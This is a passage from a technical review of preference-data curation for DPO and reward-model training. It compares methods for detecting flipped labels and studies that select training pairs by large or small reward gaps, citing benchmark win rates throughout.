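| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
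| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

A precision of 93% is impressive when 40% of the labels are flipped, since flagging pairs at random would give 40%. But the default setting misses almost half of the flips. If a developer deleted every pair it flagged, about 24% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. Setting $\gamma=6$ lowers that figure to 10% but deletes more correct pairs. Choosing $\gamma$ this well requires the true share of flips, which a developer wouldn't know for a real dataset.

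Fujisawa and colleagues describe detection as nearly perfect in a second test, on Golden HH, a cleaned version of Anthropic HH. GPT-4 had written the chosen responses in this dataset. A model could therefore detect a flipped pair by writing style rather than quality, because the response labeled as chosen wouldn't sound like GPT-4. The test is thus weak evidence of how well detection works when both responses come from the same model.

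A third experiment measured only the quality of the trained model. It used OASST1, a multilingual collection of conversations, with 40% of labels flipped. Hölder-DPO's win rate was 63.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 60.6% for Dr. DPO, 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for robust DPO. The methods ranked in the same order with a 12-billion-parameter model.

### The estimate for Anthropic HH

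Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to the original Anthropic HH labels, using Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were errors. They see support for this estimate in earlier reports that more than 25% of labels were inconsistent. But inconsistent labels need not be errors, and close calls alone can produce an estimate of 16% to 22%. The 25% estimate is better read as the share of labels that go against the pattern in the rest of the data.

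Fujisawa and colleagues print two of the flagged pairs. In one, the user asks how to take cocaine, and in the other, where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both responses in each pair go along with the request, and the rejected one is slightly more informative. The researchers conclude that the labels are reversed, because the more informative response is more helpful. But part of Anthropic HH records which response is less harmful, and an annotator could easily defend both labels by that standard, so these look like conflicts between two criteria rather than labeling mistakes.

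Removing the flagged pairs raised the win rate of every training method tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. This is useful evidence for the filter, but the experiments didn't compare it with removing the same number of pairs at random. Removing contradictory labels can also help a model even if all of them were sincere.

### Detectors that need clean examples

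Perplexity-aware correction (2024) swaps the labels of pairs whose chosen response has a much higher perplexity than the rejected one. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and its logarithm is minus the average log-probability per token. The difference in log-perplexity is therefore SimPO's reward gap with the sign reversed, apart from a scaling factor, so this method also searches the wrong-direction tail.

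An untrained model's perplexity is a poor measure of quality, as the initial gaps in Fan and colleagues' datasets showed. The method therefore needs some trusted labels to tune the scoring model first. Fujisawa and colleagues criticise this dependence on a clean validation set, but it may be reasonable for a developer who can pay for careful review of a few hundred pairs. The developer could also use those labels to test whether the detector works on that dataset's real errors, which can't be tested with planted flips.

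### When errors cluster near zero

All the flips above were random, so a pair with a true gap of 5 was as likely to be flipped as one with a true gap of 0.1. Flipping the first pair changes its gap to −5, which is easy to detect with any good scorer. But annotators who are unsure make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

The table shows how much this matters. It assumes a perfect scorer and normally distributed true gaps with a standard deviation of 2, and every label that favours the worse response counts as wrong. The labels in the first row start out entirely correct, as in the film-review test.

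| How labels go wrong | Wrong labels with gaps from −1 to 0 | Below −1 | Below −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 38% | 62% | 13% |
| Mistakes with probability $\sigma(-\lvert M\rvert)$ | 66% | 34% | 1.5% |
| Mistakes with probability $\sigma(-2\lvert M\rvert)$ | 85% | 15% | 0.1% |

The last row describes more discerning annotators, who make fewer mistakes in total. A filter with a cut-off of −1 would catch 62% of random flips but only 15% of these annotators' mistakes. The film-review test is even more favourable to a tail filter than the first row suggests, because it left out the closest pairs before flipping any labels.

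*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* includes experiments with random and gap-dependent noise, but the flipped labels record which of two preferences is stronger, not which response is better. With random flips, win rates fell as the flip rate rose from 10% to 50%. With gap-dependent noise, a label stays correct with probability $\sigma(d/\tau)$, where $d$ is the difference in strength between the two preferences and $\tau$ is a temperature. When $\tau$ increased from 1 to 16, the win rate of one version of the method stayed at 56% and that of the other rose from 56% to 59%.

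There are two reasons to doubt that this shows robustness to realistic noise, as the paper claims. At $\tau=16$, a label stays correct only 56% of the time even when $d$ is 4, so the noise is no longer concentrated on close comparisons. The second version also had a win rate of 62.4% in the main, noise-free experiment, so if the set-ups are otherwise the same, most of the drop in win rate had already happened at $\tau=1$. The experiments also evaluate only the trained models, not whether the flipped labels can be found.

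More recent work has begun to vary the kind of noise. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) presents a training method for noise that depends on a response's content and comes from several sources. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tries to correct pair labels directly and has a separate category for ties. Its tests cover flipped labels, controlled changes in the noise, and pairs that people marked as ambiguous. A tie category suits close pairs better than a choice between keeping and flipping the label, because neither order is clearly wrong.

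Noise that varies between annotators could be easier to detect than the reward gaps alone suggest. Suppose one annotator in ten answers at random and the rest make no errors. Only 5% of all labels are then flipped, and by the earlier formula, a contradicting label is more likely flipped than not only when its gap is below −2.9. But half of the careless annotator's labels are flipped. If the dataset records who labelled each pair, any negative gap on that annotator's pairs means the label is more likely flipped than not, even when the gap is too small for a tail filter to catch.

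## Whether pairs with large or small gaps train better models

ROPO and Hölder-DPO look for label errors among the most negative gaps. On the two-tailed reading, the model also has little left to learn from pairs with very positive gaps. If that is right, a developer could delete those pairs before training with almost no loss in model quality.

Several studies train a model on a small part of a dataset, chosen by reward gap, and compare it with a model trained on all the pairs or on a random subset of the same size. Some get the best models from pairs with large gaps and others from pairs with small gaps, and both choices have beaten random subsets. Much of the conflict arises because the studies compute the gap with different scorers and at different stages.

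### Why label noise could favour large gaps

The main argument for large gaps comes from Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, who call the problem parameter shrinkage. Suppose the true gap on a pair is $M$, but whoever labels it responds to $M+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is random noise that averages zero. A model that fits these labels as well as possible predicts a gap $\hat M$ with

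$$\sigma(\hat M) = \mathbb{E}_\zeta\big[\sigma(M+\zeta)\big].$$

The sigmoid flattens out above zero, so noise that lowers a positive gap changes the probability more than noise that raises the gap by the same amount. The average probability is therefore below $\sigma(M)$, and $\hat M$ is closer to zero than $M$. If $M$ is 3 and the noise is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the average of $\sigma(5)$ and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.862, which corresponds to a gap of 1.8. In a reward model of the form $r = \omega^\top\phi(x,y)$, this pulls the weights $\omega$ towards zero. With unlimited noise, the labels become coin flips and the best weights are zero.

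Selecting pairs by their noisy gap has the opposite effect, which Deng and colleagues call parameter inflation. If a developer keeps only pairs with $M+\zeta$ above 4, the remaining pairs in this example all have noise of +2, so the model learns a gap of 5 where the true gap is 3. Pairs with large gaps should also have fewer reversed labels, because noise is less likely to change the sign of a large gap.

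The two distortions need not cancel. In the example, the estimate goes from 1.8, which is too low, to 5, which is too high. A developer could also correct a uniform shrinkage by lowering $\beta$, without discarding any data, because DPO's target model depends on $r/\beta$ and halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The better reason to prefer large gaps is that a smaller share of their labels is reversed.

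The argument also implies a risk, because a model that can rank every selected pair correctly can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its weights. Deng and colleagues therefore say that training needs regularisation or early stopping. They ran into this kind of trouble when they trained two instruction-tuned models on 6,000 large-gap pairs from UltraFeedback with $\beta$ at only 0.01. The models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell by more than 10 points.

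### How BeeS combines two gaps

*Less is More* selects pairs with Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection (BeeS), which uses two scorers. The explicit gap comes from Skywork, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used as a second opinion. The implicit gap comes from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. BeeS computes this gap without the factor $\beta$.

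For each gap $m_i$, BeeS calculates a rough probability that the label is right:

$$p_i = \frac{\min(\max(m_i, L), U) - L}{U-L}.$$

The lower limit $L$ is −2. The upper limit $U$ differs between scorers and is high enough that very few pairs exceed it. The clipping stops a handful of huge gaps from stretching the scale. BeeS then combines the probabilities by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the scorers' errors are independent:

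$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose $U$ is 8 for both scorers. A pair with an explicit gap of +6 has $p_1 = 0.8$. If its implicit gap is +3, then $p_2 = 0.5$ and $P = 0.4/(0.4+0.1) = 0.8$. The table shows the same pair's score at other implicit gaps.

| Explicit gap | Implicit gap | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| +6 | +3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
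| +6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| +6 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| +6 | −2 or lower | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

An implicit gap of −2 or lower rules out the pair, however much the reward model favours the label. The scores are useful for ranking but are not real probabilities, because a gap of zero gives a 0.2 chance that the label is right when it should give 0.5. A pair therefore needs a clearly positive gap from both scorers to rank near the top under BeeS.

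### BeeS against random subsets

Deng and colleagues first compared slices of 2,000 pairs by training a Llama-3.2-3B model on each, with GPT-4 as the judge. The UltraFeedback column uses the original AlpacaEval, whose baseline model is older and weaker than AlpacaEval 2's.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest explicit gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
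| Explicit gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative explicit gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Highest BeeS scores | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with large gaps trained better models than a random subset in four of the six comparisons. But on TL;DR, the pairs with the largest implicit gaps did much worse than random ones, so a large gap from a single scorer doesn't always mean a pair is useful for training. On that dataset, choosing pairs where both gaps were large worked far better than using either gap alone. Pairs with near-zero gaps did worse than random ones in every comparison, although several of the differences are within the margin of error, about 2.5 points for a single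 win rate on the first two datasets.

These results contradict the two-tailed reading, taken literally. If pairs with large positive gaps were completely uninformative, a model trained only on them would have learned nothing, but on UltraFeedback, training on 2,000 of them produced a better model than training on all 61,000 pairs. However, Deng and colleagues removed pairs with extreme gaps at both ends before drawing the slices for the single gaps. The table therefore shows that pairs with fairly large gaps are useful, but provides little evidence about real outliers.

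Training loss fell quickly on the slice with the largest gaps and about as quickly on the one with the most negative gaps, but it levelled off at a higher value on the near-zero slice. A model can evidently learn reversed preferences as easily as correct ones when the reversed labels are consistent with each other. Near-zero pairs have no consistent pattern to learn if many of their labels are close to arbitrary.

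In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, and trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on them. They repeated this on a variant of the dataset that keeps the prompts but uses Llama's own responses. For each prompt, the reward model PairRM judged five responses, and the best and worst formed the pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

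| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base model | UltraFeedback, instruction-tuned | Llama responses, base model | Llama responses, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 6,000 | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Largest explicit gaps | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| Highest BeeS scores | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All pairs | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

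BeeS beat the random subsets by 5 to 10 points. It beat selecting by the better single gap by at most 1.3 points, which could be chance. But the implicit gap worked better for UltraFeedback and the explicit gap for Llama's responses, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

Deng and colleagues summarise the gain over training on the full dataset as 3 to 8 points, but individual results vary more. In their later tests, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral-7B but only from 50.0% to 50.2% for Qwen2.5-14B, whose raw win rate rose by 2.9 points.

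The method also helped when the model wrote new responses in each of three rounds of training. Keeping 5,000 of each round's 20,000 pairs raised the final length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base model and from 44.5% to 48.5% for the instruction-tuned one. The pairs were already those with the widest reward-model gap for each prompt, so they were clear by that model's scores, but many could still be ambiguous by a second scorer's. This experiment had no random subset of 5,000 pairs for comparison, so some of the gain may come from training on less data.

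### Small gaps when the labels don't exist yet

The argument for small gaps comes from active learning, which aims to spend a limited budget on the labels that will improve the model most. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to DPO in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, then used it to generate eight responses to each of 20,000 further instructions. Paying annotators to compare all 28 possible pairs for each instruction would be expensive, so they used the model's own implicit gap to choose which pairs to label.

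The experiments compared two kinds of selection. One chose a pair for each instruction, and the other chose which instructions to keep after picking a pair at random. PairRM was used in place of human annotators. Whether PairRM or GPT-4 was the judge, the smallest gaps produced the best models, followed by random pairs and then the largest gaps.

In one comparison, training on all 20,000 pairs gave a worse model than leaving out the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps, but a better model than leaving out the 5,000 with the smallest gaps.

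This is probably because the model had more to learn from the small-gap pairs. Its implicit gap predicted PairRM's choice only 54% to 55% of the time in the smallest-gap sets, barely better than chance. In the largest-gap sets it did so 61% to 63% of the time, so the model was a poor scorer even there.

Yang and colleagues ranked pairs by the size of the gap alone, because a gap has no meaningful sign until someone labels the pair. The model's accuracy was 61% to 63%, so well over a third of the largest-gap pairs ended up with labels that contradicted it. The largest-gap set therefore mixed both tails, and its poor results don't show that correctly predicted pairs are useless.

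PairRM also gives consistent labels, even on close pairs. Human annotators would disagree on many of those pairs, so the advantage of small gaps might shrink with human labels. Small gaps don't always win with reward-model labels either. When Feng and colleagues ran experiments on Anthropic HH prompts, choosing the widest-gap pair among eight responses did slightly better than ordinary sampling.

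### Small gaps in labelled data

Qi and colleagues applied a similar idea to datasets that already have labels. Their method keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed implicit gaps, computed with a Llama-3 model that had already been through several rounds of DPO. They then used the selected pairs to train other models. They trained reward models from Gemma-2-2B and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

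| Dataset | Reward-model accuracy: selected 10%, random 10%, all pairs | Win rate after DPO: selected 10%, random 10%, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6%, 68.8%, 70.1% | 17.9%, 16.6%, 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9%, 71.9%, 78.1% | 20.6%, 19.6%, 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3%, 70.2%, 73.9% | 18.4%, 17.5%, 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2%, 73.9%, 75.6% | 19.9%, 18.6%, 18.7% |
| Anthropic HH | 70.5%, 68.0%, 71.1% | not tested |

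Models trained on the selected pairs beat those trained on random pairs in all nine comparisons. The reward models gained 1 to 4 points. The DPO models gained only 0.9 to 1.3 points, which is about the uncertainty of a single AlpacaEval score, but the improvement is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared in all four DPO comparisons.

A selected tenth of the pairs can match the full dataset mostly because the dataset is redundant, and choosing the pairs adds only a little. Random subsets of the same size did nearly as well. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 2.6% before DPO, 17.5% after training on a random tenth and 18.4% after training on everything, so the random tenth provided 94% of the improvement.

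On RewardBench's reasoning section, however, the selected pairs gave lower accuracy than random ones for three of the four main datasets, for example 69.9% against 75.6% on RLHFlow. On the difficult chat comparisons, they gave higher accuracy for all four, by up to 14 points. Some of the benefit may come from length, since selecting the longest 10% of pairs in the Skywork dataset gave 73.0%, about a quarter of the way from the random subset's accuracy to the selected subset's.

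Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the lowest-gap pairs in Anthropic HH, and those models did worse than chance. Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on their own lowest tenth of the dataset, and it was right 70.5% of the time on RewardBench, so most of the labels in that tenth must have been usable.

The two scorers probably contradict labels for different reasons. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on the dataset itself, so a very negative gap means that a label goes against the pattern in the other labels. Iterative DPO typically trains a model on its own responses, labeled by a separate reward model. A negative gap from a model trained this way may only mean that the preferences or text it was trained on differ from the dataset's.

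This could also explain the sharpest conflict with BeeS. Both studies used UltraFeedback and computed implicit gaps with a model other than the one being trained. Yet training on the pairs with the most negative gaps worked far worse than training on random pairs in one study and slightly better in the other. The BeeS scorer had been trained on 2,000 pairs from the dataset. Nobody has swapped the two scorers to test this explanation.

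On SHP, Qi and colleagues also varied the share of pairs they kept, which gives a rough view of the far tail.

| Share of SHP kept, lowest gaps first | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 70.6% |
| 15% | 71.1% |
| 20% | 70.8% |
| 30% | 69.8% |
| 50% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 70.1% |

Accuracy rises by almost 8 points between the lowest 5% and the lowest 10%. Too little data is an unlikely cause, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3%. A concentration of bad labels at the very bottom would produce this rise. Qi and colleagues don't interpret it that way, however, and they give no random 5% subset for comparison. Their best share, 10% to 15%, may work because it includes enough good pairs to outweigh the worst ones.

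### Explicit and implicit gaps pick different pairs

The three studies used the word "gap" for different measurements.

| Study | Scorer | Stage | Gaps that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | A reward model and a small DPO model, neither being the model in training | After labelling | Large and positive |
| Yang and colleagues | The model in training | Before labelling, so without a meaningful sign | Near zero |
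| Qi and colleagues | A DPO model other than the one in training | After labelling | Lowest, including negative |

Deng and colleagues plotted explicit gaps against implicit gaps on four datasets and found almost no correlation. Pairs with large positive implicit gaps had explicit gaps anywhere from strongly positive to strongly negative, and vice versa. A pair can therefore have a large positive gap under one scorer and a large negative gap under another, so a rule such as "delete every pair above +5" would delete different pairs depending on the scorer.

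In contrast, implicit gaps from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other. A small model can therefore substitute for a larger one and use less compute, but their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate, since closely related models probably share many mistakes.

The correlation is weak partly because the scorers are weak. A small model trained on 2,000 pairs will give noisy gaps, and noise lowers any correlation. Gao and colleagues used better-trained DPO models and found some relationship. Pang and colleagues also report a clear relationship among the rating differences in UltraFeedback, Skywork's explicit gaps and the held-out DPO losses from Selective DPO.

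The Bayesian formula in BeeS assumes that the scorers' errors are independent. Even with independent errors, two good measures of the same preference would correlate, because both would follow the true preference. If the scores hardly correlate, at least one measures the preference poorly or the two measure different things.

### A measure that uses both gaps

In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the two rules on the same data. The reward model ArmoRM labelled the pairs and supplied the explicit gaps. They computed the implicit gaps from the model they were about to train, using SimPO's formula because DPO's gives zero before training. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training on the 40% of pairs with the largest explicit gaps gave better models than training on a random 40%, and so did training on the 40% with the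 smallest implicit gaps.

Those who favor large gaps and those who favor small ones can both be right about the same dataset, because they may be measuring different gaps. The explicit gap measures how much better the chosen response is, while the implicit gap measures how strongly the model already prefers one of the two responses. A model should learn a lot from a pair with a large explicit gap and a small implicit one, because the preference is clear and the model hasn't learned it yet.

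Huang and colleagues turn this into a single measure. For a fully trained model, theory says that the implicit gap on a pair should equal the explicit gap. The distance still to go is

$$M_+ = M_{\text{explicit}} - M_{\text{implicit}}.$$

A large $M_+$ can also come from a bad label, and they give an example. ArmoRM preferred a wrong answer to the correct one, with a gap of +6.2, so the label was wrong too. The untrained language model preferred the correct answer, with a gap of −5.5. $M_+$ is then 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the mislabelled pair would rank among the most valuable in the dataset. To avoid this, they use absolute values:

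$$M_{AP} = |M_{\text{explicit}}| - |M_{\text{implicit}}|.$$

The subscript stands for "alignment potential". The mislabelled pair now gets 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. The other rows below are invented for comparison.

| Pair | Explicit gap | Implicit gap | $M_+$ | $M_{AP}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled example | +6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Clear preference, already learned | +6.2 | +5.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
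| Clear preference, not yet learned | +6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Close call | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

$M_{AP}$ thus applies the two-tailed reading to the implicit gap, giving low priority both to pairs the model already ranks correctly and to pairs it ranks strongly against the label. However, it can't distinguish label errors from correctly labeled hard pairs that the model confidently ranks wrong, and those hard pairs are needed for training. The initial gaps in the ξ-DPO datasets also showed that an untrained model's likelihoods are a poor guide to quality.

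Still, the absolute values seem to help. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to recheck the top 10% of pairs by each measure, its judgments matched the labels noticeably more often for $M_{AP}$ than for $M_+$.

Training on the pairs with the highest $M_{AP}$ instead of a random 40% raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. The advantage over selecting by the explicit gap alone was less consistent. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had the model rewrite existing prompts into new ones and added 10,000 of the resulting pairs to the training data. Selecting these pairs by $M_{AP}$ instead of the explicit gap raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.6 to 2.9 points for Llama, but only 0.1 to 0.6 for Gemma.

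The measure also depends on $\beta$, which sets the scale of the implicit gap. When $\beta$ is very small, $M_{AP}$ ranks pairs almost entirely by explicit gap, and when it is very large, almost entirely by implicit gap. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has to tune $\beta$, so the measure doesn't determine how much weight each gap should get.

They also prove that choosing the pair with the largest distance $|M_+|$ at every step reaches a given error in less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes that the explicit gap is the true one, which is false for the mislabelled example that this rule would choose first. The theorem therefore supports the general idea of training on what the model hasn't learned, but doesn't justify $M_{AP}$ itself.

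### Uninformative now, or worthless?

A pair with an explicit gap of +6.2 is among the best in the dataset while the model's implicit gap is zero. Once the implicit gap has also reached 6, the model has almost nothing left to learn from the pair. Whether a pair is uninformative therefore depends on both the pair and how much the model has learned so far. Only the implicit gap of the model being trained can measure this, because the explicit gap stays the same throughout training.

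Wu and colleagues drew their histogram from implicit gaps, and for those gaps it is reasonable to suggest that the model has little left to learn from very positive pairs. This doesn't mean a developer can delete pairs with large explicit gaps before training. In the BeeS experiments, a few thousand such pairs improved the models more than random pairs did in most tests, which suggests they are worth keeping.

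A pair can also be redundant because of the other pairs in the dataset. Suppose 20,000 pairs all teach a model to answer the question instead of changing the subject. The first 2,000 might be enough, in which case the other 18,000 would add almost nothing, even though any 2,000 of them would have worked equally well. The SHP results are consistent with this. Adding the other 85% of pairs, including the whole right-direction tail, to the 15% with the lowest gaps reduced accuracy by about 1 point. The tail was unnecessary given the rest of the data, but it might have been useful to a developer who had kept only the tail.

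None of these studies includes the most direct test of the claim, which would be to delete only the extreme right-direction tail and compare the result with deleting the same number of random pairs.

### What close pairs can still teach

In the BeeS experiments, models trained on pairs with gaps near zero did worse than models trained on random pairs, and many selection methods discard such pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, the study by Pang and colleagues that reran Selective DPO, suggests that the poor results come partly from the training loss.

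The first experiments confirmed that close pairs work badly with DPO. Llama-3-8B models were each trained on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from one of three rating-gap bands, and those trained on larger gaps did better. Training on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings, where the choice of preferred response was arbitrary, lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were bad. Mistral's win rate rose slightly.

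Pang and colleagues attribute the problem to likelihood displacement. DPO rewards the model for widening the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, even if both fall, as long as the rejected one falls further. When the two responses share most of their wording, it is hard to lower the probability of one without lowering the other, so the model may become less likely to write the chosen response.

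MixDPO, the switch to imitation described earlier, trains with DPO on most of the dataset, starting with the largest rating differences. It uses imitation only for the last 7,387 pairs, whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. Such a small difference may give almost no evidence of which response is better, but the chosen response can still be a useful example of how to answer.

MixDPO also raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 5.1% to 7.7%, and that of the instruction-tuned Llama from 19.5% to 29.5%. On Arena-Hard, however, the base Llama model's win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. In an ablation, Pang and colleagues kept the first stage the same, then either continued with DPO on the close pairs, switched to imitation on them, or dropped them. Imitation gave the best length-controlled win rate with only a small drop in the raw win rate, so the close pairs were still useful in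 this setting.

The benefit is fragile, as these length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B show.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% |
| MixDPO, imitating pairs with rating differences below 0.5 | 14.4% |
| MixDPO, below 1 | 6.5% |
| MixDPO, below 1.5 | 3.8% |
| MixDPO, with close pairs chosen by Skywork's explicit gap | 7.1% |
| Imitating every chosen response, without DPO | 0.3% |

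Imitating half of the dataset cancels the whole benefit of preference training, and imitating all of it makes the model much worse than it was at the start. The chosen responses in UltraFeedback are evidently poor examples overall, so it is surprising that imitating the closest tenth helps so much. A short final round of imitation may mainly make the responses shorter. Pang and colleagues say that this stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce very long answers.

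A researcher could test whether the small gap matters by having the model imitate the same number of randomly chosen pairs in the final stage. The nearest test in the paper swaps the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest, so the model imitates the second group and trains with DPO on the first. The win rate drops to 8.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO. The drop could mean that the closest pairs are the right ones to imitate or that DPO on those pairs hurts the model, because the swap changed both at once.

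## How published training pipelines treat extreme pairs

Developers who train a model for release usually change many things at once, so their reports show what they do with extreme pairs more clearly than whether it helps. Three recent reports give numerical rules for such pairs. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, trained small models to transcribe images of Brazilian Portuguese documents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, tried to make models invent fewer details when answering questions about images. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, cleaned 40 million preference pairs to train reward models.

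| Pipeline | Scorer | Pairs it keeps | Share removed | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DharmaOCR | Ratings from a large vision-language model | Gap of at least 200 or 400 points out of 1,000, no maximum | 79% | Dropped |
| P²-DPO | Log-probabilities from the untrained model | Central 95% of gaps | 5% | Dropped |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Reward models built on human-checked labels | Gap above zero, no maximum | 35% | Language models recheck the labels; one experimental model also trains on flipped pairs |

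### A minimum gap and no maximum

Cardoso and colleagues wanted to stop their models from looping, which means repeating the same words until they reach their length limit. They collected five transcriptions of each of 23,726 pages, four from models and one reference. A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored each transcription from 0 to 1,000 on four criteria, and they averaged the scores. They then paired each transcription with every other transcription of the same page, which gave 237,260 pairs, and kept 49,170 of them.

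Cardoso and colleagues keep a pair of transcriptions only if the better one scores at least 800. The gap must be at least 200 points if the better one scores 900 or more, and at least 400 if it scores between 800 and 900. They therefore keep a pair scored 950 and 740 but drop one scored 880 and 500, which has a larger gap. They base the 800-point minimum on Selective DPO, but that method ranks pairs by held-out loss and sets no minimum quality.

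They decided against a maximum gap because they consider pairs with a good response and a very large gap instructive. One example is a correct transcription paired with a looping one, and they deliberately kept loops as rejected responses.

This filter can't find label errors. The higher-scoring transcription is always the chosen one, so no gap is negative. If the judge badly overrates the worse transcription, the mislabeled pair gets a large positive gap and passes the filter.

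Loops became rarer in all five models after DPO. A small Gemma 3 model looped on 16.1% of the 496 test pages before DPO and 4.0% after. For the two strongest models, the number of pages with loops fell from five to two and from eight to one. These results suggest that DPO on the selected pairs reduces loops. They don't show whether leaving out a maximum gap helped, because none of the models in the comparison were trained with one.

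### Cutting off both ends

P²-DPO removes pairs in both tails, as β-DPO's bell-shaped filter tends to, but it uses fixed cut-offs and does so before training. The model generates both responses in each pair. For some pairs, it is given an extra crop of the relevant part of the image when generating the chosen response, and an image with that area partly erased when generating the rejected one. For others, it generates the rejected response from a noisy copy of the image.

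The gap is the difference between the untrained model's log-probabilities for the two responses. It is not the implicit gap in the DPO loss, which is zero for every pair before training. The two responses have average perplexities of 1.76 and 1.79, which implies a log-probability difference of about 0.017 per token. That matches the reported average gap, so the gap must be a per-token average, as in SimPO.

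Zhang, Li and colleagues keep pairs with gaps between −0.174 and +0.208, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and require both perplexities to be below 2.5. Together, these rules remove 287 of 5,733 pairs. A percentile rule always removes the same share of pairs, however clean the data is. These cut-offs are also close to zero. At the upper one, the model assigns the chosen response a per-token probability only about 23% higher than the rejected one's.

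Even so, many of the removed pairs were bad. Zhang, Li and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-Max, compare the responses with one good and one poor human answer. They counted a pair as invalid if the chosen response got the lowest score or scored below the rejected one. By this test, 510 pairs were invalid, or 9% of the dataset. The filter removed 287 pairs, of which 236 were invalid, so its precision was 82% and its recall 46%.

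These figures don't fit the two-tailed reading, under which pairs in the upper tail should be correctly labeled but uninformative. Each tail contains about 143 pairs, so even if every pair in the lower tail was invalid, about 93 pairs in the upper tail, nearly two-thirds, must have been invalid too. Some of these may be correctly labeled, since a pair also counts as invalid when both responses are poor, but such a pair is still a bad example.

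The ablations remove each type of pair and parts of the training method in turn, but never the filter, so they don't show whether dropping the 287 pairs changed the trained model.

### Creating large gaps on purpose

The Allen Institute for AI deliberately widened the gaps when training OLMo 3, its family of open models. Its report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a method called delta learning, which assumes that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either one. The developers took responses that were no longer useful for the model to imitate, paired them with even worse ones, and trained on the pairs with DPO.

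In one version of this approach, Qwen3-32B generates the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, generates the rejected ones. The label depends on which model wrote the response, so the pipeline doesn't need to filter by reward gap.

Delta learning is consistent with the BeeS results, where pairs with fairly large explicit gaps were useful for training. But when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the model in training may simply learn to recognise which model wrote a response. This may have happened in the high-gap experiment by Wu and colleagues.

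*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested data from single pairs of models. The table shows how much each dataset changed the average score of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. The last row gives the result for a preference mixture designed for an earlier OLMo model.

| Source of chosen and rejected responses | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B and 0.6B | +0.15 |
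| Qwen3, 32B and 0.6B | +0.17 |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 1B | +0.78 |
| OLMo 2, 32B and 1B | +1.32 |
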